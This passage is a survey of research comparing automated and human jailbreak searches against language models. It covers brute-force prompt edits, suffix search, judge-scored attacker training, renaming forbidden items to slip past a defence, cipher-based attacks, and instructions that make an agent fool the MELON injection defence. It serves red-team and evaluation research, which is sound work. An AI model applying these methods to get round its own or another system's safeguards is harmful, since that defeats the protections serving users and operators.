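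The number of runs also matters. If the search failed to find the class in 20 independent runs, the true chance of finding it in a single run could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 failed runs, that limit would fall to about 3%.

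## How scores, feedback and budget limit a search

The number of runs in a test matters for the same reason as the number of tries within a run. If every try has the same chance $p$ of producing a working attack, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
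| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, a search needs about $1/p$ tries for a 63% chance of success, and three times as many for 95%. A million queries will almost certainly miss an attack with a one-in-a-billion chance per try, even if it is expressible and reachable. A larger budget helps only if $p$ is not too small, and $p$ depends on the proposer, the part of the search that writes the candidates. A search can also raise $p$ while it runs, if its score and the target's replies show which candidates to build on.

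### Repeated tries without feedback

The simplest searches don't use failed attempts to guide later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalisation, letter order and characters of a harmful request while keeping it readable. They sent each version to the target until a judge flagged a harmful reply or the budget ran out. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the method succeeded on 89% of 159 requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once in plain text succeeded on 0.6% of requests, while 100 tries succeeded on 41%.

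Many of these successes depended on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts again, they got harmful replies only about 30% of the time. But with 500 tries, the random edits succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as resending the unchanged request.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate to a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

When the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many tries would roughly halve that share. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate on text requests at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they underestimated the rate for the most vulnerable models.

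A power law is surprising at first, because the chance that a single request still hasn't succeeded is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$, which falls exponentially. The slower decline comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. If the density of requests with a small chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share still unbroken after $N$ tries is roughly proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty p^{b-1}e^{-pN}\,dp = \Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

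where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain an exception. On Llama 3 8B, every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average down, and the curve fell faster than any power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that progress becomes exponential when $N$ is large, and *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in the data. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once $N$ is well above $1/p$ for that request, the average failure rate must fall exponentially. A forecast far beyond the tested range therefore depends on how many very hard requests exist, and the tests provide little information about that number.

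Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak a model on any request. Even if it did, it would still miss some classes of attack, because its random edits add no sentences. It would never produce a story about a jam-maker, for example.

Adding an attack from another class can raise $p$ considerably. When Hughes and colleagues placed many examples of harmful answers before the request, Best-of-N needed 274 tries instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Best-of-N couldn't have produced this addition, which came from earlier research on many-shot jailbreaking.

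### LIAR and the optimal attacker

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes LIAR, a method that uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the proposer. GPT-2 adds up to 30 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and the result is sent to the target model. Across six target models, the average success rate was 32.7% with one try, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. If every request had a 32.7% chance of success on each try, at least one of ten tries would have succeeded 98% of the time. Some combinations of request and model must therefore be much harder to jailbreak than others.

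Beetham and colleagues also derived a bound on how far LIAR falls short of an optimal attacker:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{N-1}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the proposer's probability distribution over suffixes, and $\rho^*$ is the optimal attacker's. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is large if the proposer would rarely write the suffixes that the optimal attacker writes.

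A small bound doesn't mean that the search is likely to succeed. Suppose that only one suffix works, and GPT-2 generates it once in a billion tries. The optimal attacker always uses that suffix, so the divergence is $\log(10^9) \approx 20.7$, and with 1,000 tries the bound on the gap is about 0.02. But the chance of finding the suffix in 1,000 tries is only one in a million, so the actual gap in success rates is almost 1. The inequality therefore can't be a general bound on that gap.

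A safer guarantee is that the best of $N$ independent draws scores higher, on average, than a share $N/(N+1)$ of everything the proposer generates. With 100 tries, LIAR should find, on average, a suffix in about the top 1% of what GPT-2 generates, but every suffix in that top 1% may fail.

LIAR also samples each token only from GPT-2's 50 most probable choices. If the optimal attacker uses a suffix with a token outside those 50, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. LIAR leaves the original request unchanged, so it can't replace a forbidden word with a harmless one, as meaning displacement requires. More tries bring Best-of-N closer to the best random edit and LIAR closer to the best GPT-2 suffix, but neither method is guaranteed to cover all attack classes.

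### What a search can learn from a failed try

Suppose an attack needs three features, each appearing independently in 1% of candidates. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, the search needs about a million tries on average, because a candidate with two of the features gets the same result as one with none. If the score rises with each feature, and the search can keep the features it has found, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in all.

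When every nearby candidate fails, a yes-or-no result gives the search no direction. The search could send each prompt many times and compare success rates, but distinguishing reliably between a 1% and a 2% chance of success would take over 2,000 queries for each prompt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, showed that an automated search can still succeed with only one bit of information per query.

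Most searches do better with a graded score. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which trains an attacker model on a judge's scores. In each cycle, the attacker writes many prompts, the target answers them, and the program pairs prompts that led to high-scoring replies with ones that led to low-scoring replies. Training on these pairs makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that led to high scores. The researchers chose a judge with a continuous score because the attacker could learn nothing from yes-or-no scores on requests where every attempt had failed.

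Training against an easier target can also give an attacker model more feedback. An attacker trained against Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of 40 requests to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with its own content filter, while one trained against GLM itself succeeded on 85.0%. The researchers suggest that Qwen gave more harmful replies early in training, so the attacker had more successes to learn from. However, the difference is only three requests.

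### Agreeable openings and harmful answers

GCG and many later searches give a prompt a higher score when it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with one specific agreeable phrase. The score doesn't measure whether the model agrees in other words or what it writes after that phrase.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, address the narrowness of the target by accepting any reply with the intended meaning. In effect, they replace the probability of one reply $y^*$ with the combined probability of a set $Y$ of equivalent replies:

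$$\log p(y^* \mid x) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a change to a prompt raises the chance of "Here's how to make plum jam" from 1% to 40%, but leaves the chance of "Sure, here is a recipe" at 0.1%. If a search rewards only the second opening, the score won't improve and the search may discard the change. Lian and colleagues argue that a fixed target often traps a search in a local minimum, where no small change improves the score even though better prompts exist elsewhere. Their method uses a broader target and had an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models. But it also builds readable prompts in a different way from GCG, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the broader target.

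*ECHO* instead scores the whole reply for harm. Its search edits individual words, for example by substituting synonyms or swapping neighbouring words. One experiment, which tested 100 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, changed only the score and kept the search procedure, operators and budget the same.

| What the search rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A random number | 1% |
| Keywords from the request that appear in the reply | 2% |
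| Probability of an agreeable opening | 8% |
| Predicted harmfulness of the whole reply | 59% |

All four searches could produce the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the score affects which attacks a search can find. ReGap had improved a suffix search in a similar way. But the comparison somewhat favours the harmfulness score, because ECHO's developers had tuned the search's edit frequencies to maximise it. Llama 2 is also an old model, and prompts that ECHO developed on open models succeeded on only 10% of requests to GPT-5.4, even with 25 prompts per request.

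Most of ECHO's measured successes appear to be real. Two people who had not seen the automated scores rated 200 of its replies and judged 70.5% and 72.5% of them harmful, compared with 71.0% for the classifier used in the experiments.

The choice of score can exclude a class of attacks. If a bedtime story gets the model to reveal a jam recipe, the reply may begin with "Once upon a time". A search that rewards only replies beginning with "Sure, here is" would give that attack a low score and probably abandon it.

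Scoring the whole reply creates a different problem if mildly harmful replies earn partial credit, because the search can then raise its score by moving away from the original request. The IHO researchers trained PAIR's attacker model against a well-defended version of Llama 3. The average harm score on new requests rose from 0.014 to 0.046, but the success rate fell. They suspect that the attacker model had learned to ask milder questions, which got slightly harmful answers more often.

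### Goals that become usable later

A search's early steps can determine which attacks it finds later. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, by Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a suffix search that changes its goal as it proceeds. Like GCG, it needs the target's weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The program samples replies that the target might give to the current prompt.
2. It chooses one that a judge rates as harmful, relevant and useful, and makes this reply the goal.
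3. It adjusts the suffix for up to ten steps to make the goal more likely.
4. It samples again in the next round, because the new suffix has changed which replies are likely.

In one example on Llama 3 8B, the program mostly chose refusals as its goal replies in early rounds. In round eight, it found a clearly harmful reply to use as the goal, and the attack succeeded. Xiu and colleagues argue that the search could not have reached this goal in round one, when the model was very unlikely to give such a reply. The final suffix was already in the attack space, but the search needed the earlier changes to find it.

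Progress was also uneven. The model refused again in round seven, just before the attack succeeded, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements might have dropped that line of prompts. In another example, the program found a harmful goal in the first round, but the model didn't give a full harmful answer until the seventh. These two examples were selected, so they illustrate path dependence but don't show how common it is.

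In a comparison on four models, the full method succeeded on 98.8% of requests within 300 optimisation steps, compared with 53.2% for the best of four earlier methods. Changing goals probably accounts for only part of this lead, because the method also varied the suffix length and used GPT-4o's ratings both to choose goals and to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

ECHO's comparison of search procedures is further evidence of path dependence. ECHO explains that a search that always builds on the best prompt so far misses strong prompts it could reach only through different early choices. Strategy collapse is a similar problem.

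A small budget may therefore end a search just before it starts to work. Xiu and colleagues also ran their method on 40 open models with no limit on rounds, and reported success on all 100 requests to each model. On MiMo-7B-RL, a typical request took two rounds but the hardest took 926. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request needed more than 30 rounds, the limit in the comparison with earlier methods. A tester who stopped at that limit would have concluded that the model could resist those requests.

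### How judge errors invent and hide successes

An unlimited search also gives its judge unlimited chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the failures. The chance that it reports a success on any one try is

$$ps + (1-p)e.$$

Even if an attack never works, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 will report a success on about 60% of requests when each request gets up to 926 tries. This matters for Xiu and colleagues' 100% success rate, because their search continued until the judge reported a success and they checked only some of the replies by hand.

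A false success can also end a search before it finds a real one. Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, and the judge wrongly flags one failure in 1,000. About 99% of searches that stop at the first reported success will have stopped at a false one. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand and encountered this problem. On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the success rate seemed to level off, partly because false alarms had ended some searches that might otherwise have succeeded.

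The IHO researchers found that automated judges overstated success by up to 213%. The largest overstatement was for an attack without IHO's training, used against a version of Llama 3 that often responds to harmful requests with incoherent text. The judge gave a success rate of 36.7%, which fell to 11.7% after one of the researchers labelled all 65 flagged replies without knowing which attack had produced each one. IHO still did better than the other attacks in the human evaluation after a similar correction.

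The measured rates also depend heavily on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. The table shows results for 60 requests to Qwen2.5-32B with 512 tries each, using two thresholds on the same judge's scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| IHO | 100% | 88% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 45% |
| PAIR | 98% | 68% |
| GCG | 95% | 68% |

Best-of-N ties for first at the lower threshold but comes last at the higher one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar reversal on Gemma 3 1B, where Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Best-of-N doesn't use the judge's scores to write new prompts, but its many tries still give the judge many chances to make a mistake.

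A search that does use those scores may find replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open models. The human ratings did not consistently rise as the attacks progressed, which suggests that some of the searches were improving their scores without producing more harmful answers. Four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance in a balanced sample. However, the sample included only replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are close to random on all replies.

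Using several judges may not solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Franco's requirement that four of five judges agree should remove many isolated errors, but not errors the judges share.

Judges can also miss real successes, especially when the replies look unusual. After a meaning-displacement attack, the model might explain how to bake a "zebra" without mentioning cake, and a judge that hasn't been given the code may rate the reply harmless. AutoRISE had a similar problem when GPT-5.4 replied in a cipher that the judges couldn't decode.

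If an attack works on 1% of tries and the judge recognises only 5% of its successes, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success but only a 5% chance of producing one that the judge recognises. A search that builds on high-scoring attempts will probably abandon the attack, and the tester may conclude that the model resists that whole class of attacks.

Neither human study measured how often this happens, because people labelled only replies that a judge had flagged as harmful. A tester could estimate it by having people check a random sample of the replies that the judge rated safe. The sample would need enough replies from each attack class to show whether the judge misses some classes more than others. The people checking would also need to see the full prompts, because without them they might miss the same coded answers as the judge.

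## Human and automated attackers compared

Letting people attack the same models can show what an automated search misses. If people succeed where a program fails, a working attack exists that the program either could not produce or could have produced but didn't. Most comparisons record only how often each succeeds, which doesn't distinguish these explanations, and few test people and programs under the same conditions.

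### The 2024 comparison

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked versions of Llama 3 8B protected by recently published defences. They used an ordinary chat window and had at most 30 minutes per request. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, without seeing one another's attempts. Six programs, including GCG and PAIR, attacked the same requests. The programs' combined figure counts a request as a success if any of the six succeeded on it.

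| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT, which trains the model under attacks on its internal activations | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |

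Human attackers had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated attacks combined, even though their successes were judged more strictly. Every success needed approval from GPT-4o and one person, and human successes also needed approval from a second person.

The testers could also continue a conversation for as many turns as they liked, while every program had a single turn. Of the testers' successes, 91.6% took more than one turn. Their single-turn successes amount to only about 6% of the requests across these three defences and a fourth, closed one. This doesn't show how people would do if limited to one turn, because nobody asked the testers to try that.

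The testers also had more experience. Most had tested pre-release versions of at least three leading language models, and they used tactics developed over dozens of commercial projects. The programs ran with default settings, although GCG had access to the model's weights and the testers did not. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The testers' comments are more informative about attack classes than the success rates are. The RR model tended to produce gibberish when its reply used certain words. One tester asked it simple questions to learn which words caused this, then started again. This time the tester described the forbidden things without using their real names and gave them harmless ones. In the plum jam example, the tester would describe a spread made from boiled plums and sugar, tell the model to call it a "band", and ask how to make a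 band.

This is a form of meaning displacement, and the testers were using it a year before Yona and colleagues described Doublespeak. The tester stated the new meaning outright, whereas Doublespeak relies on the model to infer it. GCG could not have produced this attack because GCG leaves the request unchanged. PAIR's attacker model could have written it, but the success rates don't show whether it ever did.

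### How much the extra turns explain

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, turned the testers' successful conversations into single prompts. Three fixed rules put the testers' messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short Python program, and left out the model's replies. On four models, including GPT-4o, these prompts had success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations.

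The original conversations were at a disadvantage in this test. The published data set omits the models' replies, so the researchers had to replay the testers' messages as a fixed script, whatever the new model answered. Ha and colleagues also took the best result from the three single-prompt versions of each conversation, which gave those versions extra chances. None of the four models had the defences from the 2024 study.

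Even so, many of the finished attacks evidently did not need several turns. The turns probably helped the testers find the right messages, since a partial answer shows which approach is worth continuing. Once a person has found those messages, a fixed rule can combine them into one prompt, but a program that starts with only the harmful request would still have to find them.

Programs can now hold long conversations too, so this is no longer an advantage that only people have. An early example is Crescendo, which approaches a harmful request through a series of milder ones. Li and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet available. Ha and colleagues cite success rates for it of 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. Newer systems such as X-Teaming and EvoSynth also attack over several turns, with the high success rates reported earlier. These results don't show how these programs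 would have done against the 2024 defences.

The number of turns can still affect how secure a model appears. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) recommends reporting success rates for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and reviewing by hand any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points.

### People with and without code

A later study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website of security puzzles. In many of the puzzles, the user tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret, which is related to jailbreaking but doesn't test refusals of harmful requests. Users could type messages by hand or write code to send them. Those who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only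 by hand.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation works best on puzzles that reward systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes do better when a puzzle needs creative reasoning. In one puzzle, the attacker had to get a chatbot with database access to reveal the contents of a hidden table. An automated session failed 613 times before a small change in wording worked. In another puzzle, a user working by hand got the secret in 12 attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

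There is only weak evidence that some puzzles favour people. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, and chance could explain the five exceptions, since no more than about 15 users automated their attacks on each. The clearest result was on a puzzle called deeptweak, where 9 of about 16 users who automated found a solution and none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did.

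Successful users were usually faster when they worked by hand, by a factor of 5.2 at the median. However, people rarely write code for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so the puzzles users automated were probably harder. The speed results also fit the proposed categories poorly. On one puzzle that Mulla and colleagues describe as systematic exploration, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8.

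Automated sessions may have succeeded more often partly because they made more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. The initial labelling rules classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Users also chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled.

Crucible would count a success as automated even if a user thought of the riddle and then wrote code to try hundreds of versions of it, so it doesn't compare people with programs that search by themselves. Its results show that people often do better when they can use code, but not that a program would have found the riddle by itself.

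### People and programs against the same defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack:

- a gradient-based search over tokens
- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts
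- a competition with more than 500 human participants

The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of the 12 defences was Circuit Breakers, the method behind the RR defence in the 2024 study. In that study, the six programs succeeded on 8.3% of requests against RR, and people succeeded on 51.7%. The new reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests that Nasr and colleagues used. Unlike the 2024 testers, it could use the probabilities that the target assigned to chosen replies to score its attempts, and its attacker model received a description of the defence. The two studies may also have used different versions of the protected model. But the result is strong evidence that the 2024 programs did badly because those particular searches were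 weak, not because no program could find a working attack.

The most direct comparison covers 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This compares the best of many people with a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

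More runs would probably narrow the gap. If the search had a 69% chance in every scenario, three independent runs would succeed in

$$1-(1-0.69)^3 \approx 97\%$$

of them. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help because the results varied a good deal from run to run. The people had handicaps of their own. Nobody told them which defences they faced, and they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

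Automated search can also succeed much more often when it has information about a defence. The defence MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON concludes that hidden instructions caused it. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on one Llama model without a description of how the defence worked. When the researchers supplied one, the search quickly found instructions that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. An observer might have credited the same discovery to creativity if a person had made it, but the program made it after being given only a description.

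The search tried many encodings, languages, formats and disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. We can't tell from the success rates whether people used a different strategy in the nine scenarios where the search failed, or a better version of one it had already tried. A researcher could find out by identifying why each winning human attack succeeded, then checking the search's log for attacks of the same class.

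### What experienced testers submit

Experienced testers produced most of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and five came from organisations that specialise in such testing. Most of the others came from published research. The catalogue describes only two as strings found by a program.

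Templates and encoding rules can produce all 28 attacks, 19 of which use ciphers. One cipher turns letters into chess moves, and another turns them into animal names. The other nine attacks include role plays, prompt injections and strings of adversarial text.

The testers' advantage seems to lie mostly in finding attacks rather than in writing text that fixed rules can't express. A person worked out a method once, and a short program can apply it to any request. If the advantage were mainly in the writing, more of these attacks would probably need a new story or argument for each request.

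This argument has two limits. First, the researchers needed attacks they could apply to every question in five benchmarks, so they may have passed over ones that depend on a tailored story or a long conversation. Second, some fixed rule can express each cipher, but a particular search may not include that rule. A search that combines only reversals and letter shifts will never produce the chess cipher. A search that writes its own code, such as AutoRISE, could produce it, but only if it first generated the idea of using chess moves.

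Experienced testers don't always find the best attack. Most of the 28 attacks fail against Anthropic's current filters. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests and three Claude models, one human-made attack got past the filters 84% of the time on two of the models. The most successful attack overall was the boundary point attack, which an automated search found.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

The FAR.AI leaderboard provides the broadest comparison for leading models in mid-2026, and it also supplied the earlier comparison of random and expert choices from one library. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the library's building blocks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a few themselves. A program and an experienced tester each combined these building blocks into attacks, and software then ran all 1,500 attacks and scored the replies.

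To limit the cost, the team tested the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and each of five areas of harm:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in an area and advanced if it succeeded on at least half.
2. It then faced 24 different requests and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in that area, and the team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

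Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in these tests, and neither did two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The team estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on random combinations to find one universal jailbreak for each of the four newest models.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 |
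| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,000, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, explains that these costs are for an attacker who already has the team's software. This makes them more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The counts of universal jailbreaks may be too low, since the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes in a human-labelled sample.

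The expert's much higher success rate on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence that prior knowledge helps, because the expert had no advantage in turns or feedback. More of the expert's attacks also worked in three or more areas of harm. But the expert had to choose from a fixed library, so the test could not show whether people would invent a class of attack outside it.

A person with more freedom and time might still break the two stronger models. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the institute's team had jailbroken every system it had tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A tester held to the 2024 study's 30-minute limit would have stopped long before jailbreaking a model that takes 7 hours. The talk predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't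 show how long they would take to jailbreak.

### Missed classes or unequal conditions

People worked under better conditions than the programs, which could explain most of the gaps in success rates. The 2024 testers had many turns while the programs had one, the injection competition compared hundreds of people with a single run of a search, and FAR.AI's expert knew which attacks usually work. When programs had better scores to guide their search or more information about a defence, their success rates rose sharply.

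Success rates are a poor measure of who discovers new classes of attack, because a program can succeed on every request using a published method, while a person can invent a new method that works only occasionally. Many programs also start with attacks that people discovered, as RedDarwin did with its library of 47 published attacks, so some of their successes depend on that earlier human work.

The best evidence here that people find classes of jailbreak that automated searches miss comes from the testers who renamed forbidden things in 2024. They noticed that particular words caused the RR model to fail, so they avoided those words. A language model could in principle make the same inference from the same replies. PAIR's attacker model also saw the target's replies, but its instructions steered it towards other approaches. It may have failed against RR because it never generated the idea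 of renaming things, or because it had too little time and guidance to make the idea work.
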